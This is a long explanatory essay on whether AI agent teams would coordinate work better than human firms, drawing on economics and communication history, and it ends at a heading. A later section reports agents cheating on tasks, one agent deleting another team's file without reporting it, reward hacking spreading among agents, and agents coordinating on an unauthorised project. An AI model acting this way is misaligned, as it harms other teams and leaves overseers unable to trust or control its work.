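# Would faster communication between AI systems divide labour and coordinate work better than human institutions?

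## Why dividing labour costs communication

Division of labour means splitting a task into parts that different workers carry out, so that each worker can specialise. It raises output, but someone then has to decide who does what, pass half-finished work along and make the parts fit together. The time and resources this takes are the coordination cost. Firms, markets, contracts and managers exist at least partly to keep it down.

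AI systems can now take part in such work as *agents*, which pursue a task over many steps, use tools such as a web browser, and send messages. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. Several agents that work on one goal and can communicate form an *agent team*, which many writers call a swarm. Often one agent, the planner, splits the task among worker agents. The language models inside agents read and write in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and the companies that run the models charge by the token.

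Hadfield and Koh set out the case that teams of AI agents would divide labour and coordinate work better than human institutions do. They suggest that human nature keeps firms from growing without limit. People can communicate only at a limited rate, whereas artificial agents can send and process information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design agents that never shirk. Sceptics answer that the hard parts of coordination are trust, incentives and checking, which faster messages don't provide.

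The optimistic case combines four claims: AI systems communicate faster than humans, they convey more information, this speed and capacity make a finer division of labour worthwhile, and the result works better than human institutions. Evidence that AI systems communicate faster does not by itself show that they organise work better.

AI systems can exchange text much faster than people can. Human speech conveys around 35 to 40 bits per second across languages, at about six syllables a second, according to the neuroscience paper *Professional or Amateur?*. The flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, which is perhaps ten to thirty times as fast as a person talks. That gain is large but limited, and email already moves finished text between people in moments. The gap is widest in reading, since the same model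 can take in up to a million tokens at once, more text than *War and Peace*. However, the fastest of the more than 250 models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* are not the ones with the highest intelligence scores.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from Google DeepMind, that copies of one AI model can hand over more of what they know than people can at any speed. A person handing over a job has to summarise what they know, and some of that knowledge was never in words. The copies share the same weights (the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves) and can hand over a complete working state, such as an entire codebase or a half-finished derivation.

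### From the pin factory to the cost of coordination

The classic account of why anyone divides labour at all is Adam Smith's, in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith had seen a small workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations, with some men doing two or three. Together they could make upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Working alone and without training, Smith reckoned, none of them could have made twenty. (The figure of eighteen probably comes from the French *Encyclopédie* of 1755, as an editor's note to the chapter points out, so the passage is not pure eyewitness reporting.)

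Adam Smith gave three reasons why dividing labour raises output. Workers become more dexterous, they lose no time moving between different kinds of work, and people who attend to one operation all day tend to invent machines for it. As evidence for the first, he reported that a blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred a day, while boys who had done no other work could each make over 2,300.

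These reasons apply differently to AI agents. A copy of a model does not grow more skilful with repetition unless its developer trains it further, and it does not saunter between jobs, as Smith complained that workmen do. Identical copies also start with identical skills. They benefit from dividing work mainly because they can work at the same time and each can focus on a smaller subject. So dividing labour may well benefit agents less than it did pin-makers, even if communication also takes them less time.

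Smith thought the size of the market set the main limit on specialisation: a man who only points wire needs buyers for a great many pins. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, disagreed. In their model a good requires a whole range of tasks, and a shortfall in any one of them holds back the output of all. A team of *n* identical workers splits the tasks evenly. The benefit per member, *B*, rises with *n*, because each worker can put more study and practice into fewer tasks. The coordination cost per member, *C*, rises with *n* as well. Net output per member is

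*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *H* stands for the workers' general knowledge. The team should grow until one more specialist adds as much to the cost as to the benefit. If the benefit is still ahead when everyone in the market has joined, market size is the limit, as Smith said. Otherwise coordination costs stop the process earlier, and Becker and Murphy think this is the more frequent case in modern economies.

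They support this more with examples than with statistics. Most pediatricians in a city do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often do not know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Historians do not each specialise in three or four years, because they would have to keep consulting whoever studied the years on either side. Childhood cancer and liver disease do have their own specialists, because the extra knowledge is worth the extra trouble.

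Faster messages between AI systems would help with only some of what goes into *C*. Becker and Murphy include breakdowns in communication, but also shirking, which becomes more tempting as each member's share of the output shrinks; "hold-up", where a specialist whose part is indispensable demands a bigger share; and misleading information that members pass to one another. They add that the cost depends on whether workers trust each other, whether anyone enforces contracts and whether the law is stable.

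### Firms, owners and checking

Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) asks why firms exist if prices can coordinate everyone. Its answer is that using a market has costs. Buyers have to discover prices, negotiate, and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), adds inspections and the settling of disputes. Economists call these transaction costs. Inside a firm, one contract replaces many, because the worker agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits. But direction has its own costs, and managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market. Markets can also draw on what Friedrich Hayek called dispersed knowledge. Cheaper communication has no fixed effect on the size of firms, because it can lower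 the costs of both markets and management. Coase argued that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising. By the same reasoning, cheaper communication between AI agents could favour one very large firm or many very small traders.

Firms and markets have to cope with people who want different things. The *owner* of an agent is the person or organisation it acts for, which economists call the "principal". The *principal-agent problem* is the loss that arises when an agent's aims differ from its owner's and the owner cannot fully observe the agent, as with a builder who earns more by working slowly. *Private information* is something one party knows and may gain by hiding or misreporting, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. *Verification* means checking that a message is true, a piece of work is correct or a promise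 has been kept. Faster communication does not replace verification, because it speeds up false reports as well as true ones.

Hadfield and Koh take seriously the possibility that developers could build agents that share their owner's aims. Such agents would have no inclination to shirk, so they would need no monitoring. But Hadfield and Koh also point out that the goal a developer specifies is incomplete, as every contract is, so nobody can be sure what an agent is really pursuing. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, which makes using one copy to check another less effective.

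### A team in which everyone must confer

Communication limits a team even when everyone is honest. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if each part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part, the effort of coordinating *n* parts grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Three workers form three pairs, four form six, and eighty form 3,160.

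Suppose that each person supplies *w* hours a week and that each pair costs the team *c* hours. The hours left for actual work are then

*wn* − *cn*(*n* − 1)/2.

A newcomer to a team of *n* adds *w* hours a week but uses up *cn* hours in communication, where *c* is the time each pair needs, so the team's productive hours stop growing when *cn* reaches *w*. By calculus, the peak is at *n* = *w*/*c* + 1/2. With a 40-hour week and half an hour per pair, the best team size is about 80. With three minutes (0.05 hours) per pair, it is about 800. The simplest argument for agent teams is that faster communication raises the best team size.

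Eighty people supply 3,200 hours and lose 1,580 of them to conferring, which leaves about 20 hours of work each. A team of ten gets nearly 38 hours from each member. At 161 people, conferring takes up all the available time. The team of 800, whose conversations take much less time, still gets only about 20 hours from each member. Faster communication therefore makes a bigger team worthwhile and raises total output tenfold, but each member achieves no more than before. Any rise in output per head would have to come from specialisation, the benefit *B* in Becker and Murphy's model, which this formula omits.

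No sensible manager would run eighty people this way. If everything goes through one coordinator, there are only 79 channels, and communication takes about 40 hours instead of 1,580. But those 40 hours fill the coordinator's week, and Luis Garicano's model of hierarchies is about this scarcity of attention. An agent team is therefore competing with a firm whose managers have already arranged the work so that most employees never need to speak to each other. Quicker conversations are a much smaller advantage over that kind of firm.

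Each message between agents uses tokens when one agent writes it and again when each recipient reads it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) counts repeatedly sending context, keeping a shared picture up to date and rigidly formatting messages as internal transaction costs, to be weighed against the gains from specialised roles.

Imas and colleagues model a similar trade-off with a differently shaped curve. In their worked example, the best size of a firm is 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1, where *y* measures how well its members coordinate on average. The best size is six when *y* is 0.75, the value they assign to human specialists, and would be about 57 at 0.97, the value for their most talented coordinators. When *y* is above 1, there is no best size, because every extra member raises output per head, however large the firm is. This never happens in the pairwise formula, however small *c* becomes.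 The best size therefore depends heavily on whether AI only reduces the effort of coordination or changes how that effort grows with the number of members. Imas and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question and note that today's agent teams still coordinate poorly.

In both their model and the pairwise formula, greater competence raises output at every team size but doesn't change the best size. If everyone produced twice as much in an hour, the peak would still be at 80, so smarter agents alone are not a reason for larger teams.

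### Aims, errors and sequence

The pairwise formula assumes that all *w* hours go honestly towards the common goal, so it leaves out conflicting aims. It also leaves out errors. If each handover preserves the meaning 99 times in 100, a job that passes through a hundred handovers arrives intact only about 37% of the time. Verification improves that figure but adds work, whereas faster handovers leave it unchanged.

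It also ignores steps that have to wait for other steps. Brooks contrasted reaping wheat, which any number of people can share, with bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns. Debugging software is often closer to the second. Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit. If a fraction *f* of the work is sequential and *P* workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

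1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*P*).

If 5% of the work is sequential, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many workers are added. Amdahl (1967), the paper behind the law, contains no equation. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had noticed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought this overhead would limit the speedup from parallel machines to five to seven times, even allowing generously for improvement.

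The usual objection to the law is that it assumes a job of fixed size. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, noted that the sequential share can shrink until it hardly matters when problems get larger, and a team of thousands of agents might well take on larger problems. Agents that think faster than people also finish the sequential steps sooner. But that advantage comes from each agent's own speed, so a single agent working alone has it too.

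Amdahl's paper also shows why "better" is too vague. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, so the pair is faster but delivers less for each unit of hardware. Claims about agent teams therefore need three separate measures: the quality of the result, the total resources used by all the workers, and the elapsed time. The thousand workers in the example above finish 19.6 times sooner than one worker, but if they are paid throughout, their wages are about 51 times as high. Agents have an advantage here because they use no tokens while waiting, whereas waiting employees still draw a salary. Whether the tokens used for messages and checking cancel out that advantage depends on the task, whether the agents share an aim, and who verifies the work. Showing that a team of agents outperforms human institutions also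 requires measuring a human institution on the same task.

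## The proposal for a firm staffed only by AI

In the boldest version of the optimistic case, AI systems do every job in a company, including the chief executive's, and the company grows far larger than any human one could. The proposal is based on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a capable person can do. Nobody has yet run a large company this way, so the argument rests on economic reasoning, and there are no figures for the quality, cost or speed of such a company's work to compare with those of a human firm.

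### Why companies stop growing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai begins with what limits the size of human companies. Companies in many industries benefit from being larger. A software company pays to write a program only once, however many copies it sells, and a telephone network becomes more valuable to each customer as more people join. Yet companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai attributes this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people involved and eventually cancel the benefits of size.

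One less familiar reward he lists is that monopolies in different industries gain by merging, because they can then supply each other at cost. Suppose only one manufacturer makes a product, at $20 a unit, only one retailer sells it, and customers buy 100 − *P* units when the price is *P* dollars. The manufacturer earns most by charging the retailer $60, and the retailer then earns most by charging customers $80. They sell 20 units and make a combined profit of $1,200. If they merge, the retailer can get the product at its cost of $20, charge $60 and sell 40 units, for a profit of $1,600. Customers pay less and the merged company earns more because there is only one mark-up instead of two.

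Human companies can make gains like this too, but they have more people to coordinate after every merger. Dai argues that an AGI company would avoid most of this added difficulty if all its workers were copies of an AI that was *intent-aligned* to the chief executive, meaning that it tries to do what the chief executive wants. Like the loyal agents that Hadfield and Koh describe, these workers would need no monitoring. They also would not put effort into looking good or withhold useful facts from other departments.

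In a comment under the post, Dai explains why the hidden facts matter. A monopolist who knew what each buyer was willing to pay could charge each of them a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers won't say, since an honest answer would raise their price. The monopolist has to guess one price for everybody and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Two copies of one AI serving the same person could get this kind of information by asking each other.

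*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes, as the limiting case, an economy in which copies of one AGI control everything. Dai says he can't see why this wouldn't be best if only efficiency matters. He also thinks some governments may notice this, nationalise their industries and put one AGI in charge, and that other countries would then struggle to compete. Nick Bostrom had made much the same point about loyalty in his book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a company whose parts have no preferences of their own has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach.

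### Copying the staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how a firm staffed only by AI would work internally. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. He complains that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and overlook what a large number of them would gain from being digital.

Patel's main example is Google. It cannot hire a million engineers as good as its best ones, because few such people exist and each took decades to train. If an AI reached that standard, Google could copy it, including its judgment and its *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people can't put into words. Spreading the cost of training over thousands of copies would also make it worth training each kind of specialist much more deeply. This partly answers the doubt, from the example of Smith's pin-makers, about how much agents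 gain from specialising. A copy may not become more skilful through repetition, but a company has to produce a skilled one only once. The company could also copy whole teams, and assign a thousand copies of one successful team to a thousand projects.

Patel thinks management would change even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee around 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and summaries. Copies of an AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, check every change to the code and answer every customer. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned. It might do so by reading written summaries, exchanging internal states or editing its own weights. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one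 AI, which would simulate the effects of different strategies before choosing one.

He also borrows the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A successful human company can open a new office but can't be sure of reproducing its culture there. An AI company could copy its culture along with its staff, and competition would then select among whole companies much as natural selection does among organisms.

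In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo had similarly argued that even developers who trained only one AGI would want to run many copies and connect them so that each could use what the others found out. He pointed out that humans came to dominate chimpanzees through the accumulated culture of millions of people, and that no single person's intelligence would have been enough. But he was less confident than Patel that such a group would act as one. Its members might have different goals, which would make the group less single-minded than one AI of equal ability. They would also need norms for working together, and good norms would themselves make the group more capable, as the rules of a debate can make it easier or harder to tell who is right.

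Ngo thought that the parts of a single AI would probably work together more efficiently than separate AIs, because its developers train the parts as a whole. He suggested that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a group of agents may outperform every one of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same resources, because setting up and maintaining the organisation also takes work. The case for dividing labour within Patel's company therefore depends on how it compares with one larger AI as well as with human firms.

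### How much of this is communication?

The advantages that these writers describe have different causes, and faster messages would supply few of them.

| Claimed advantage | Who proposes it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need no monitoring and hide nothing from each other | Wei Dai, Patel | Shared aims |
| The best workers and teams can fill every post | Patel | Copying |
| The chief executive's judgment reaches every decision | Patel | Copying, and enough computing power |
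| Years of strategic planning fit into a short time | Patel | Speed of thought |
| Everyone can use what any copy has learned | Patel, Ngo | Communication, and a way to absorb what arrives |

If the staff of a human company could instantly send one another any amount of text, the company would gain only part of the advantage in the last row, because it would still have to find, train and supervise good people. An AI company whose copies could communicate only by ordinary email would lose much of that advantage but keep those in the other rows. Dai's argument would hold almost unchanged, since the costs he wants to remove come from conflicting aims.

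Even the last row depends on more than message speed. If 200,000 copies each wrote 78 tokens a second, the speed of the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier, they would send the centre 15.6 million tokens a second. A central AI that could take in a million tokens at once would reach that limit in about a fifteenth of a second. If the copies reported only 1% of what they wrote, it would take a little over six seconds. Patel would reply that the centre can run on as many chips as the company will pay for. But if a thousand copies at the centre each read a different stream, they then have to tell each other what matters, which starts to bring back the filtered summaries that limit a human chief executive.

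The best argument for giving communication more weight came from one of Dai's critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the post "quite compelling" on the assumption that AGI systems can be intent-aligned. However, when he worked in large companies, his main difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that people had conflicting aims. Perfectly loyal workers would face the same difficulty, and explaining the whole plan to all of them might take more effort than it was worth.

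Wei Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division of a merged company could run like a separate business, while the chief executive looked for the rare cases in which coordination adds value, such as divisions supplying one another at cost. The merged company would then need little more communication than the separate companies had. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete, so the company would stop learning from which firms succeed and which fail. Dai thought separate accounts for each division could reveal the failures. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the bigger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had also remarked that people with identical values can coordinate badly, and Dai never found out what other factors Hanson meant. Neither man had data on which problem is larger.

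Patel takes from Coase only the principle that firms get larger when their internal costs fall. But AI could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, which leads some economists to expect smaller firms. To predict larger ones, Patel has to show that AI will reduce costs more inside the company. He argues that exact copies should understand each other better than they understand anyone else's AI. Trade secrets and privacy rules also favour coordination inside a company, since it can let its own agents pool what they learn but has good reason to keep that knowledge from a rival's agents. However, competition law already blocks some of the mergers that companies want, and Shah saw little reason for that to change.

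Dai noted that many intellectuals once concluded, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets. He called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, which he was also doing.

### A central planner with enough bandwidth

The precedent is the socialist calculation debate, a long argument about whether a planner could run an economy without markets. Ludwig von Mises began it in 1920 by arguing that machinery and other capital goods have real prices only if people own and trade them, so a planner could not tell which uses were wasteful. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) disputed their assumption that the board could have the information it needed.

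Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that much of it goes out of date quickly. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts his examples, which included knowing that a lorry will otherwise travel half empty, or that there is spare stock to draw on when supplies fail. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. A price is a very short message, so a market coordinates people with little communication.

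Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death. He argued that a computer could now solve the equations of an economy in less than a second, which made the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device. A faster computer helps with the arithmetic but does not answer Hayek's objection, which was about where the numbers would come from. Patel's account of the filtered reports that reach Pichai describes the same problem within one company, and mega-Sundar is a proposal for solving it.

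Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI changes the answer, and they use a model of ownership to show how. Imagine a headquarters and a number of cafés, each with its own manager. The manager can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to do so if she owns the café, because she will then have something to live on if she falls out with headquarters. Let *α* be the value of her extra effort when she works alone, as a fraction of its value when she works with headquarters. Headquarters, for its part, can make effort more valuable by directing the cafés jointly, and *λ* is the factor by which it does so. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more if

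*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If *α* is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This threshold assumes that headquarters can obtain the manager's local knowledge. If she can't pass that knowledge on, as Hayek believed, an oven is no use to headquarters without her, and under the model it is better for her to own it.

Headquarters also has limited attention. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can attend to only *K* of them, the condition becomes

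*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and *α* still at 0.2, a headquarters that can attend to ten of them must make effort about 12 times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be better. If it can attend to all hundred, effort need only become about 1.2 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises *K* and also turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere. They therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

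But the model is about companies with human managers, where ownership matters only because it motivates people to make an effort. Managers who were AI copies and cared only about the joint result would make the right effort whoever owned the ovens, so the model would give no reason to prefer either arrangement. It gives much stronger support to the prediction that AI will centralise existing companies than to Patel's company without people.

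Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite American retailing as evidence. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, much more in sales than in staff. This evidence fits the prediction but only weakly supports the claim that centralised firms coordinate better, because a large chain can also gain market share by buying its competitors or bargaining harder with suppliers. The closest the chapter comes to a trial of an AI-run business is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made the main decisions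 for a small shop in 2025 and failed to make a profit. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Higher bandwidth removes the problems of volume and delay in Hayek's objection. Walmart's headquarters can know within moments what a distant store has sold, which no planner could in 1945. Where milliseconds matter, a local machine will still react sooner than a distant one because no signal travels faster than light, but a central AI could place a copy of itself there.

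Tacit knowledge is harder to share, because a fast channel can't carry what nobody has managed to express. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can recover some of it by learning from recordings of experts at work. Copying an AI also copies its tacit knowledge, which is stored in its weights. But a copy has only what the original knew when it was copied. If the copy then works in a café for six months, it has to send back what it learned there. Agents today mostly keep what they learn on the job as written notes, which leave out the tacit part, so the company would also need a good way to merge what its copies have learned. Human customers and workers also know a great deal that no AI has learned. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention facial expressions, unusual tastes and rare cases with little data, though they expect this remainder to shrink.

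People may also have reasons to misreport what they know. Soviet factory managers understated what their plants could produce because an honest figure would have led to a higher target. Faster communication with Moscow would not have changed that. Shared aims would remove the problem inside Dai's company, but not between the company and its suppliers or customers, who hold much of the scattered knowledge Hayek described.

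Dai's reasoning ends with one AGI in control of the economy, whereas Patel wants to keep the market as a check. He argues that a company that plans everything internally can drift away from what its customers want, and that losses eventually correct it. In a footnote, he adds that the conflict of interest between executives and shareholders would get worse, because the AI executives would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know roughly nothing.

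### Whether the copies would serve their owner

Shareholders in that position would have to trust the AI. Copies of one model may agree perfectly with each other and still all do something their owner does not want, so besides shared aims among the staff, Dai's argument requires intent alignment, which he assumes.

There is now some evidence on how far current models fall short of what this proposal requires. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent can cheat by fooling the automatic scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or breaking a limit it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file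 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

An owner would have far less cheating to worry about with some models than with others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant.

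A large company would make many runs, however, so even a small rate matters. If the runs were independent, the chance that 100 of them would all be clean would be 45% at a rate of 0.8% (0.992<sup>100</sup>) and 1.5% at a rate of 4.1%. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the chance of 100 clean runs falls from 30% to about 0.03%.

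Gray Swan built the scenarios to test for cheating, so they probably contain more temptation than ordinary office work, and these numbers should not be treated as forecasts for it. No human employees took the same test, and human companies also tolerate some corner-cutting. But the figures do undermine the idea that an AI company could do without monitoring. Its owner would still need some way to catch the bad runs, and checking is one of the costs that Dai hoped to eliminate.

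The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because agents that communicate can copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. When agents were then given new problems and an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those that had not.

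Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the first cheat, 34% of later agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The rates Gray Swan measured on individual runs may therefore be a poor guide to a team whose members read each other's work. Patel's copies could spread bad habits as quickly as discoveries, through the same channel.

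A company could limit the damage by keeping its agents apart, or by removing rejected work before other agents see it. Keeping agents apart gives up much of the shared learning that Patel and Ngo expect, and removing rejected work requires a fast, reliable reviewer. Separation can also fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on a project that nobody had authorised.

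## The telegraph and the mobile phone in markets

Patel's company is still hypothetical, but economists have measured what happens when news between people suddenly travels faster. In 1866 a telegraph cable linked American cotton merchants with the British market, and from 1997 mobile phones let fishermen in southern India check prices while they were still at sea. Railway companies used the telegraph to run their own trains, but the merchants and fishermen ran separate businesses, each for its own profit, so their markets are evidence of what faster communication can do when people do not share an aim.

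### Cotton and the Atlantic cable

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, reconstructed the daily cotton trade between New York and Liverpool for a year before and a year after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened on 28 July 1866. Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought it at the New York exchange and shipped it to the Liverpool exchange to sell to cotton mills, so they had to guess what the mills would pay when it arrived. Before the cable, their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship and was on average ten working days old. The cable cut that to 1.3 days. Steinwender's data cover 604 working days and come from newspapers in the two ports, which printed prices, shipments, freight rates and the date of the latest foreign news.

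On 30 September 1865, before the cable was in use, demand for cotton from the mills rose, and within two days the Liverpool price went from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound. A steamship reached New York on 2 October, but it carried Liverpool prices from 23 September. The New York price jumped only when news of the increase arrived on 9 October, and merchants then began shipping unusually large amounts. With a cable, they could have started about a week earlier.

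Faster news narrows price gaps between markets by letting merchants see sooner where a good is more expensive and send more of it there. The extra supply lowers the price at the destination, and the extra buying raises it at the source. This trade, which economists call arbitrage, stops when the price difference no longer covers the cost of transport.

After the cable opened, the average gap in cotton prices between the two ports fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound. The gap's variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. Average daily shipments rose by 37%, and their variance more than doubled. This greater variation in shipments was an improvement, because merchants were now sending more cotton when the mills needed it and less when they did not.

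There are good reasons to credit the cable, although a comparison of two years just after the American Civil War could easily mislead. Four earlier attempts had produced at most a connection that lasted three weeks, so nobody could have planned around the date. The results hold when Steinwender allows for freight costs and the supply of cotton. Bad weather slowed some steamships and the cable sometimes broke, so the news took longer on some days than others, and each extra day of delay went with a rise of about 23% in the variance of the price gap. That estimate falls to 15%, and becomes much less certain, once she allows separately for the overall change after the cable. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool prices that ships had brought, not the newer ones that had yet to reach New York.

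Steinwender then estimated how much the misdirected cotton had cost. If the Liverpool price on arrival was higher than the New York price plus transport, merchants had sent too little, and if it was lower they had sent too much. The loss is at least

(*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub> − *τ*)<sup>2</sup> / (2(*b*<sub>D</sub> + *b*<sub>S</sub>)),

where *p*<sub>L</sub> is the Liverpool price when the cotton arrives, *p*<sub>N</sub> the New York price when it left, and *τ* the cost of transport. *b*<sub>D</sub> and *b*<sub>S</sub> measure how steeply prices respond to quantity among buyers and suppliers. Because the formula squares the gap, one large mistake does more harm than several small ones, and about three-quarters of the benefit came from calmer price gaps. In total the cable was worth about 8% of the value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4% to 13%. This figure leaves out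 the cost of laying and running the cable.

### Sardines and mobile phones

Cotton keeps for months, but the fishermen in *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) had to sell their sardines the same morning. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews in northern Kerala, India, every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. The crews sold at fifteen beach markets about 15 kilometres apart. Most of the markets opened only from five to eight in the morning, and a boat could rarely reach more than one. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish in the sea, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish.

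Phone companies built towers near the shore, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, far enough to cover most of the fishing. Coverage came to the three regions at different times, so Jensen could compare a region that had just received it with those still without it. The table gives his averages from before and after coverage began in each region.

| Region | Coverage began | Crews selling away from their home market | Price variation between markets | Crews unable to sell their catch |
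|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhikode | January 1997 | 0% → 34% | 68% → 14% | 8% → 0% |
| Kannur | July 1998 | 0% → 36% | 55% → 12% | 4% → 0% |
| Kasaragod | May 2000 | 0% → 30% | 54% → 14% | 6% → 0% |

Price variation here means the standard deviation of the price across a region's five markets, as a percentage of the average price. It changed little in the regions that did not yet have coverage.

The boats took the same amount of fish to beaches where people wanted it, often after phoning several buyers and agreeing on a price at sea. Fuel and phone bills added 72 rupees a day to a boat's expenses, but revenue rose by 205 rupees. Profits went up by about 8%, and shoppers paid about 4% less for sardines. Crews without phones also gained, because other boats now avoided beaches that already had too much fish, but their gain was only about half that of crews with phones.

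### Later visits to Kerala

Jensen's result became famous, and other researchers later checked how far it holds. Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, drew on three months of fieldwork in 2012, with 80 formal interviews. They accepted that phones had made the markets more efficient, but found that the fishermen relied on relationships that Jensen's account leaves out.

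The largest sardine boats, with crews of 45 to 50, borrowed from investors at several landing places. Each main investor gained the right to auction the boat's catch at his own landing place. Owners chose these investors so that they would know an auctioneer wherever the price was best. Smaller boats usually had one investor and mostly sold at home. The owner of one smaller boat explained that he would not know enough about the market or the buyers at another landing place and would need help. Srinivasan and Burrell found no crews selling directly to strangers simply because the strangers offered the best price.

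They also found loans that obliged borrowers to sell their catch to the lender, and buyers who colluded to keep prices down. Jensen had asked about both but heard no reports of either. The trade may have changed in the eleven years between the studies, or his survey may have missed these arrangements.

Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims about Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, rejects Jensen's conclusion altogether, arguing that Jensen confused correlation with causation because smaller families, new industry and money sent home by migrants could all have raised the price of fish. But Jensen's main finding was that the gaps between prices closed soon after coverage arrived in three places, in three different years. A gradual rise in incomes would be very unlikely to do that. Steyn also writes that fishermen in only one region began selling elsewhere, but in Jensen's data all three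 regions changed once they had coverage.

Steyn is more convincing on whether the result applies elsewhere. When he visited fourteen landing centres in 2014, people told him that large trawlers typically fished 70 kilometres or more from shore, far out of phone range. Agents who had advanced money to the boats required them to bring the catch back, so a phone call could not redirect it. Jensen's finding looks sound for the beaches and years he studied, but it depended on crews being free to sell elsewhere, and probably on their knowing someone there.

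### Why more speed soon stops helping

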